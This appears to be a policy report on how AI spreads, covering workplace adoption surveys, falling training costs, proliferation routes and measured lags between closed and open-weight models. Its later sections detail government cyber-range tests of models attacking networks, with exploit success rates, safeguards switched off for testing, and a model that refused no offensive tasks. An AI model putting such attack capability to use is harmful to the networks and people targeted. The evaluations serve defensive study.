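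If every employee eventually uses AI daily, a logistic curve through the last two August figures reaches 50% of employees in the second half of 2029 and takes about eight years to go from 10% to 90%. Electricity spread much more slowly, taking about four decades to reach 70% of American households. If only half of employees will ever use AI daily, the curve through the same two points reaches 38% by late 2029. The two curves predict 25% and 23% for August 2027, so another year of data may not be enough to tell which ceiling is right. Daily use is also a loose measure, since it includes someone who asks a chatbot one question each morning.

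Daily use of AI varies widely between industries. According to Gallup, 44% of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. This supports their premise about safety-critical work, but a one-year change that ended two years ago is weak evidence for a forecast covering decades.

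Estimates of AI adoption are lower when they count firms than when they count workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI much more than small ones. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. A forecaster could therefore start an adoption curve at 18%, 32% or 41% for the same country at almost the same date.

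Survey wording also affects measured adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, and has since asked about "any of its business functions". If the two series are joined, some of the effect of the new wording will look like growth. Allen finds that adoption rose by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old question. Under the new one, it stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

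Firms' plans have been a reasonable guide to their AI use over the next few months. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that use in June matched that figure. In the first months of 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that a quarter of firms were using it, according to Census figures. Plans cover only half a year, but they reflect what firms know about their own budgets, which a curve fitted to past adoption does not.

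Evidence that AI has changed what organisations produce is weaker. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations with AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. People seem to be doing the same jobs but spending less time on some steps.

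Company accounts show even less. In the survey behind McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them more productive, yet the share who reported that it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit had hardly changed in a year. Among organisations that use AI, 44% had begun scaling it across the whole enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. Output could still have risen despite the weak effects on profit, because competition may pass the gains to customers if all the firms in an industry become more efficient together. But the combination of rising use, satisfied users and little reorganisation resembles the early decades of electric power.

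AI use is growing too quickly to safely forecast that most workers will take decades to start using it every day. The claim about large economic effects depends on the reorganisation of work, which is at an early stage, and none of these surveys has followed it for long enough to show how fast it is happening.

### Whom firms copy

The Bass model assumes that everyone responds to the share of the whole market that has already adopted. Two studies of European firms suggest that firms respond to a much smaller group.

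In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 3,316 firms in 12 European Union countries, as part of a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. In late 2025 they asked each firm to guess how many similar firms had invested in AI, first in its own country and then in Germany, France and Italy. They told a random half of the firms the true figures. Then they asked every firm what it now believed about its competitors and what share of its own investment would go to AI over the next year.

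Most firms had underestimated the share of their competitors investing in AI, by 14 percentage points on average for domestic competitors and 7 for foreign ones. Firms that learned the true figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, against 8.33% for firms that learned nothing. The researchers then used the random differences in what firms learned to estimate the effects of beliefs about domestic and foreign competitors separately. Raising a firm's estimate of the share of domestic competitors investing in AI by one percentage point raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no statistically significant effect.

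Firms may copy domestic rivals because they fear falling behind, or because a similar firm's decision suggests that AI would benefit them too. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated markets, which fits the fear of falling behind, but they could not fully separate the two motives. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?* describes an earlier, similar experiment in Italy by several of the same researchers, in which factories that learned they were behind their competitors began installing or upgrading robots.

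This means each country's adoption curve needs its own imitation term, driven by adoption at home. With average Bass coefficients in both countries, a country that starts five years after a leader would reach half its market 6.5 years after it starts if its firms copy only each other, but after about 3.1 years if they copy the leader's firms instead. A single curve for all of Europe would include some of that catching up, and the experiment found no sign of it.

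The results also suggest that imitation depends on how many adopters a firm thinks there are. About 28% of the surveyed firms had invested in AI, so an average underestimate of 14 points means that firms put adoption at roughly half its actual level. Publishing accurate figures could strengthen imitation at little cost, and might do the same for safety measures, though the experiment did not test that. The figure of 0.57 describes planned spending over 12 months, so it is not an estimate of the Bass coefficient q, which describes the rate at which firms actually adopt.

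Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2023) measured AI adoption by firms in *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*. They trained a language model to classify 1.1 million companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland by whether their websites in 2022 showed that AI was a core part of the business. Only 2.2% qualified. Surveys in several European countries gave about 10%, probably because they also counted firms that barely used AI. The researchers then used the hyperlinks between some 380,000 of the firms to map their business relationships.

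When the share of AI adopters in a firm's region or industry was one percentage point higher, the firm's own chance of adopting was about 0.2 points higher. Firms were also more likely to adopt if they had links to firms with deep knowledge of AI, especially mutual links. Mutual links to firms with only superficial knowledge made no detectable difference. Adopters were closely linked to one another, often over long distances, but were on the edge of the wider business network. Only 4% of all firms had a link to any firm with AI knowledge. Dahlke and colleagues call this a rather closed system and think it probably hinders wider diffusion.

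The study covers a single point in time, so it cannot separate imitation from other reasons why adopters cluster. For example, firms near a research centre may all adopt AI because they hire from the same university. The data also predate the mass use of chatbots, which require much less expertise and, the study suggests, could help AI spread beyond the clusters. A smaller survey of almost 1,400 Swiss firms found similar patterns, but it covers 2019 and 2020, also before chatbots were widely used.

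If the clusters are real, the imitation term should depend on adoption among a firm's neighbours, partners and industry peers. A forecaster using one national curve might then mistake a pause for the national ceiling, because adoption could level off in the software industry while most other firms had yet to see a neighbour use AI. Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024), in *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, likewise found that AI jobs in the United States grew more slowly in places far from centres of AI research, and that state borders explained a fifth of the effect.

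European adoption is uneven in this way. *AI diffusion in the EU* (Salas Fumás, 2026) reports that the share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.6% in 2021 to around 20% in 2025, with more than 35% in Scandinavia and less than 10% in parts of southern and eastern Europe. If every firm eventually adopts AI, a logistic curve through the two EU averages reaches 50% of firms in about 2030 and 90% in about 2038. Weak imitation across borders would slow the last part of that curve further.

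### Slow adoption delays harms and defences

Some harms require wide adoption. AI can misdiagnose patients only in hospitals that use it, and a fault in one model can disrupt a whole industry only once much of that industry depends on the model. Rapid job losses also require many employers to change how they work. For harms like these, slow diffusion gives regulators time to learn from early failures, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope.

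Slow adoption in workplaces holds back protection against the harms that a few people can cause, without delaying the harms themselves. A hospital that takes years to approve a diagnostic tool may also take years to approve an AI system that looks for weaknesses in its network, and defenders are often slow to install even ordinary software patches. The firms least likely to copy early adopters, such as small ones far from any AI cluster, may be the last to get these defences. Because attackers choose their targets, these firms could become more attractive to them as others improve their protection.

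The Singapore Consensus puts the lag between closed and open-weight models at 3 to 12 months, while the curve for EU firms takes about five years to rise from 20% to 50%. Defensive tools may spread faster than that, since a hospital under attack has a more urgent reason to act than a firm that hopes to write reports faster. Some defences also reach customers without each having to decide to adopt them, as when a software supplier builds protection into an automatic update.

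## Falling training costs and access to dangerous capabilities

Training a model with a dangerous capability takes a great deal of computation, or compute. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls quickly, even if hospitals and firms adopt AI slowly. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, a language model, cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. On average, the cost fell each year to roughly a quarter of the previous year's for the classifier and about a third for the language model.

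### The access effect and the performance effect

In the cost-threshold model of Pilz and colleagues, a developer spends i dollars on compute. The number of operations this buys depends on hardware price performance, f_h, and the performance p that those operations achieve depends on algorithmic efficiency, f_a. Together they give

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Chips and algorithms improve, so the same investment i yields higher performance p each year, and the curve of performance against investment moves up and to the left. The move left means that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. This is the access effect. The move up is called the performance effect, because a given budget buys better performance.

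Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean a direct measurement, such as a language model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as finding a flaw in a program, and it may appear suddenly as performance improves.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide numbers for these curves. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to the number of operations used in training, F:

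C = k ln F + A.

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, and k measures how much extra compute raises the score. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that A rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. A developer that keeps its compute fixed therefore gains about 0.3 points a year, which is the performance effect. A developer that keeps its score fixed can divide its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year, which is the access effect. For comparison, GPT-4o scored 1.77 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

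### Capability X

Pilz and colleagues follow an imaginary "Capability X" through three groups of actors. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as a big company that adds AI to its products, spend significant sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors include individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. At first nobody can afford to train a model with X. As training becomes more efficient, the large investors can afford it first, then the secondary actors, and eventually individuals.

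Suppose X costs $100 million when a large investor first achieves it, and the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year. The price reaches $1 million after ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years. If the number of operations a dollar buys also doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for machine learning chips, the price falls by a factor of about 8.5 each year. It then reaches $1 million after 2.2 years. After 4.3 years it reaches $10,000, which many individuals could afford.

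The large investor also benefits from better chips and algorithms. By the time a secondary actor can train a model with Capability X for $1 million, $100 million buys what $10 billion would have bought at the start. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, a hundredfold advantage in compute corresponds to 0.77 points, which is nearly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The large investor may well have found a more dangerous Capability Y by then.

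If budgets stay fixed and everyone has the same chips and algorithms, the lag between two actors is

ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln g,

where g is the factor by which the price falls each year. The lag stays the same from one capability to the next. Faster progress shortens it, which leaves defenders less time to prepare.

Leaders' budgets have grown, and at the rates above, each doubling adds about four months to the lag. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest developers doubled their spending on training every two years. Computing capacity has grown faster recently. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, although data centres also run models for users.

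### How certain the rate is

The sixfold figure has a very wide margin of error. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The first two families imply that the compute needed falls four- or fivefold a year, but the third implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses slower rates, about threefold a year for algorithms and 1.3-fold for hardware.

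| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly gain in operations per dollar | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Years from $100 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 6-fold | None | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 50-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Even a correct average would give only a rough date. As Pilz and colleagues note, algorithms usually improve through separate inventions, so the price may barely move for a while and then drop.

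A more serious problem is that the rate may differ between large and small developers. Ho and colleagues assume that it is the same at every scale, and say they lack the data to test this properly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of recent years. At small scales, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

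Most of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as models grow. The largest is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The researchers estimate that it would need 77 times as much at the scale of the leading models of 2017, though this is a long extrapolation because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little.

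This matters for the access effect because a fixed capability needs less compute each year, and new algorithms may improve the efficiency of these smaller training runs less than that of the largest ones. Suppose the compute needed for X falls sixfold in the first year, fourfold in the second and threefold in each year after that. With no change in hardware, the price takes 3.3 years to reach $1 million and 7.5 years to reach $10,000, compared with 2.6 and 5.1 years if compute kept falling sixfold a year. These rates are invented, but they show that a slowdown at small scales would delay access for individuals much more than for companies.

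### Whether such rates still hold in 2026

The latest evidence from the frontier suggests that algorithms are still improving quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. GPT-4, from 2023, was probably the first model to take more than 10^25, so these Claude models used less than ten times its training compute, although they are far more capable.

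Ho and colleagues found that frontier scores rose by 0.55 points a year. If all of this gain had come from better algorithms, with no extra compute, then by the equation above the compute needed for a given score would have fallen about 26-fold a year, and X would cost $1 million after 1.4 years. This is an extreme case, because compute did grow, but it shows how much the forecast depends on how much of the gain is attributed to algorithms and how much to compute.

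Progress may also be speeding up. AP (2026) reported in November that an independent analysis found Anthropic developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If algorithms everywhere improved twice as fast as before, the 2.6 years in the example would become 1.3. But one company's pace does not show that algorithms are improving faster elsewhere.

Kaplan's data also show that loss can be a misleading measure of performance. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks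 and is rewarded for doing well. A forecaster who tracked only the cost of reaching a given loss could miss a large fall in the cost of a dangerous capability.

A sixfold yearly fall therefore does not look too fast for frontier developers in 2026, but it may well be too fast for others, partly because of scale and partly because leading developers keep their best algorithms secret.

### Using stronger models for defence

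Pilz and colleagues conclude that large compute investors will usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities. They can therefore test for these capabilities and warn governments before most other actors can train similar models. By the time others can train such models, the large investors will have stronger ones, which they could use to build defences. For example, a leading developer's model could find software vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them, or detect disinformation that those models produce.

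Leading developers may be further ahead than their products suggest. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, notes that the charts include three unreleased models, the latest of which scored well above Anthropic's best released model. Large developers can also run many copies of their models at once, which helps with large tasks such as checking all the software in a hospital.

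If the worst dangers appear first in a few companies, governments can begin by overseeing those companies through mandatory testing and information-sharing. Pilz and colleagues think this could address the most severe risks "at least for a time". After that, as in Toner's uranium comparison, there are too many developers to watch, so defences need to be ready by then.

A lead does not guarantee that anyone will build those defences. Developers may overlook a capability until their model is widely available. Governments may need to pay developers to build defences that mostly benefit other people. Some defences also need legal permission. A system that responds to cyberattacks may need access to sensitive networks and authority to act without waiting for human approval, and one that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

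### Where the advantage fails

A leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys very little improvement. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a content filter already catches most harmful phrases and a better language model would add little. Once leaders reach a ceiling, cheaper training only helps others catch up. Leaders could still run more copies of their models, but they could no longer count on having better ones.

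In fields that favour attackers, possibly including biology, even a much better model may not be enough to defend against attacks. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may have to restrict dangerous capabilities in these fields before they spread, though they doubt that even global coordination could fully control them.

Some dangerous models might never need a large training budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Many actors can afford to train such a tool as soon as someone works out how to build it, so the largest developers may not be the first to find the capability and may have no time to prepare defences. But a specialised tool is only part of what someone needs to make a weapon, and governments can still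 control laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Secret algorithms widen the leaders' advantage at first. In 2019, OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

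Suppose followers' algorithms improve only threefold a year while the leader's improve sixfold. With hardware improving as before, a follower with $1 million would wait 3.2 years for Capability X instead of 2.2. But if the leader's methods leaked after two years, the follower's costs would immediately fall by three-quarters. Secrecy can therefore give defenders more time, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to predict when that time will end.

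Small developers are poorly placed to develop their own substitutes for those secret methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett examined 36 innovations in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the innovations that took significant resources to develop, the compute required for development doubled each year. Cheap training therefore depends partly on expensive research that others have paid for.

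Actors who download or steal a model's weights avoid these training costs. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might attempt theft. Estimates put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, much less than the 2.2 years in the example. If developers soon release a capability openly, a forecast based on training costs will greatly overestimate how long most actors will have to wait for it.

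Defending with stronger models also depends on leading developers being able to control them. If they cannot, using such a model for defence could itself be dangerous. A responsible developer might not deploy it, or might slow down to work on safety, but falling costs would eventually let someone else train a similar model. A pause among leading developers would therefore work best while few others could afford to continue, and a long pause would need wider agreement and oversight of computing power.

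### The "SHADOW" pathways

Pilz and colleagues discuss these other routes as limits on a model that centres on large developers. Kembery's Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), focuses on the routes themselves. Kembery argues that governments rely on a "Big Compute" view of AI, in which dangerous models come from a few companies with huge, visible data centres. Five developments could undermine that view: small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight models ("SHADOW").

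Kembery relies on the access effect most when discussing small models. The dissertation cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level falls a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. Small models can also learn from large ones. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on textbook-style material generated by GPT-3.5, and they matched or beat some models with about twice as many parameters. Kembery calls this a "slipstream effect", because progress at the frontier also helps the models behind it. If the effect is strong, a leader that builds a better model for defence may also help others get a dangerous one sooner, which would weaken the case for relying on the leader's advantage.

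Hidden models escape regulators' attention because they use too little compute for reporting rules to apply, their developers do not report them properly, or they operate from countries with weaker rules. Kembery acknowledges that a model becomes harder to hide as more people use it. But a small group planning an attack would not need many users.

Augmentation makes an existing model more capable without training a new one. Users can give it better prompts, connect it to tools or train it a little further on specialised data. Kembery cites an estimate that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, for less than 1% of the cost. At the 8.5-fold yearly rate above, that would make a capability available about 9 to 17 months earlier. Augmentation can also make a model more dangerous after its release. Kembery prefers the term "high water mark"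 to "frontier" because older models remain available for people to improve.

Decentralised training, which spreads the work over many computers in different places, had the weakest evidence in 2024. Kembery accepts that such networks did not yet play a significant role, noting that Akash, a marketplace for computing power, offered only 85 of a widely used type of AI chip, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Open-weight models were already competitive. Meta's Llama 3 matched or beat closed models only a few months older on several tests, and people could combine it with any of the other techniques.

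The five pathways are a framework for thinking about spread, and Kembery doesn't estimate how likely each one is or how fast it will develop. Kembery admits that small models might stop improving, or that better large models might make them less attractive to build. The framework still includes actors we would miss by looking only at training budgets, such as someone who downloads an old model and improves it at home. Kembery would therefore put more effort into controlling access to dangerous algorithms, overseeing decentralised compute and protecting information that makes models more dangerous.

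Anthropic's figures have made the concern about small models more pressing. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's description covered only most of its models, so the largest could have used more computation. The figures also do not show that an ordinary developer could match Claude with 10^26 operations, because Anthropic has methods and researchers that others lack.

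Falling training costs create a problem for rules that apply only above a fixed amount of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models. Since June 2026 the company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 1.3 years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability, and if it applied to all developers, each cut would bring in more small ones.

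## Measured delays between the first developer and the next

Forecasts based on training costs often predict that followers will wait years to catch up. Researchers can also measure a lag after the fact by comparing the date when the first model reached a given capability level with the date when the first model from a later group matched it. Most of the lags they measured in 2026 were between two and seven months, because a few well-funded companies now give away models that hardly anyone else could afford to train.

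### GPT-3 and its imitators

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, but let people use it only through an interface that OpenAI controlled. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) investigates how similar models came to exist elsewhere, using case studies of GPT-3 and eight models like it. It considers the spread of datasets, algorithms and code as well as trained models. All of these can spread when a developer publishes them, when another developer replicates them, or when they are leaked or stolen.

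GPT-3's abilities took seven months to spread to a rival laboratory and a little over two years to reach the public. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind finished training a larger model, Gopher, that December but did not announce it for a year. Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 and offered the weights to approved researchers in May 2022. In July 2022 BigScience, an international research project, published the weights of BLOOM, a model of about the same size, for anyone to download.

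Cottier judges that a lack of computing power held followers back most, and a lack of engineering expertise second most. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its spread by giving other organisations a reason to build something similar. The steady publication of tools, datasets and smaller models also sped it up, because each made the next large model easier to build.

The two-year delay reflects conditions that have since changed. In 2020, few companies were trying to build such a model, and ChatGPT did not exist. The delay is also hard to compare with later figures, because it measures how long others took to build a model of roughly the same design and size, whereas later studies compare test scores.

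### How to calculate a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a simple rule. For each open-weight model, take the day its weights became public, look back to the first day when a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score, and count the days in between. If T(s) is the date when closed models first reached a score of s, then a model with that score whose weights appear on day t has a lag at release of

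t − T(s).

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November.

By 3 December the figure had risen to 93 days, though neither model had changed. Nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the best one available still matched the closed models of 1 September, which was now 29 days further in the past. This running lag grows by a day every day and falls only when a better open-weight model comes out. If a better open-weight model came out every 90 days, always 64 days behind on release, the running lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109. One person could therefore report a lag of two months and another a lag of five months for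 the same set of models, and both could be correct.

Neither figure predicts when open-weight models will match the current best closed model. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on 3 December with a score of 368, but a running lag of 93 days does not mean that an open-weight model will reach that score in 93 days. The lag at release is more useful to defenders because it shows roughly how long they had to prepare before an open-weight model caught up.

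Raschka gives the lag at release for five prominent models.

| Open-weight model | Released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Amazon Ergo was the best American open-weight model but not the best overall, so its release gave attackers nothing they could not already get from Kimi. Its lag matters to those who will only use American models, as some government agencies might, because they had to wait about three months longer. The other four lags average 90 days and show no clear trend. Using each to predict the next would have missed by between 31 and 59 days, a large error relative to that average.

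### Lags in general ability

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a series of similar measurements. Several of them use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, or about 7 ECI points. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI put the average at four months and 8 points. The one-month rise is smaller than the usual difference between one release and the next, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

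The scores behind the second figure show how much the measured lag depends on the matching rule. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in April 2026 and scored 149.9. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, so the lag under Raschka's rule was at least eight months. But Claude Opus 4.5, which was only four and a half months old, had also scored 149.9. Using the most recent closed model with a similar score therefore gives about half the lag of using the first. The two rules differ most when frontier scores have not risen for a while, as at OpenAI, where GPT-5.1 scored no higher in November 2025 than GPT-5 had in August.

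Errors in the scores make these delays uncertain too. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, also from April, scored 151.6, between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both of those came out in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. But Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for its score. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 would have passed it eight months earlier. At the top, Kimi K2.6 would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, which was six weeks old, and would hardly have been behind at all. The uncertainty in the delay is probably smaller than this, because some of the error is likely to shift all the scores in the same direction.

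### Lags in hacking ability

A general index mixes dangerous skills with harmless ones, so it is a poor guide to how long defenders have. AISI therefore measures hacking separately. In July 2026 it estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, based on two kinds of test.

The lower figure, four months, is GLM-5.2's lag on 70 short tasks. A data analyst could manage the easiest, while the hardest usually take more than ten years' experience in security. AISI gave each model five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the older closed models at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

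The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are few of them. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

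AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the two ranges overlap, and the later one is based on two open-weight models.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3. According to TechInformed, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It was further behind at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts to produce the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the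 target. The most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index.

Epoch AI has a hacking version of its index, which draws on about fifteen tests. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on it in October was GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4, a March model with 157, and two April models, GPT-5.5 with 162 and Claude Mythos Preview with 165. They get a lag of six to seven months by counting back from October. This is a running lag, which would have been shorter on the day GLM-5.3 came out. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

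In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the gap at about four and a half months.

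The first new range, Doing Life, is a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi completed them all in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and can reach only one vulnerable website. Kimi finished this version in one of ten attempts. Mythos 5 never got past step 21, but the two models' average performance was similar. Each successful run with Kimi cost about $42. Neither model could break into the third range, Zero Energy, which has no weaknesses that its designers know of.

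The test included so few attempts that Kimi could be considerably better or worse than Mythos 5 despite their "comparable" results. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%. Nobody defended the test ranges, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the results do not show how either model would do against a company whose security staff were watching.

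Moonshot had apparently tried to lengthen this lag. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive abilities before releasing it. But Faisal notes that Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks, and that the testers did not have to modify it or trick it into helping.

### Why the figures differ

The measured lag probably depends most on the choice of tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main intelligence index. On Zero Energy, Kimi failed all 12 times, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A forecaster with only the index result would conclude that there was no lag. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on one of Epoch AI's less alarming tests, in which models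 must work out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

Open-weight developers may find some skills harder to copy than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, could explain why Kimi K3 did well on ordinary tests but poorly at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. AISI switched off such safeguards when it tested the American models, so it measured abilities that outsiders could hardly have copied. If this is right, safeguards on closed models lengthen the lag in the areas where they apply. There is no direct evidence of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, though, and its successor caught up with Mythos 5 on the ranges a few months later. AISI's December test did not include writing exploits, so that part of the gap may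 remain.

Test scores may also understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones in practical work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own offices, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, on which the closed models did best.

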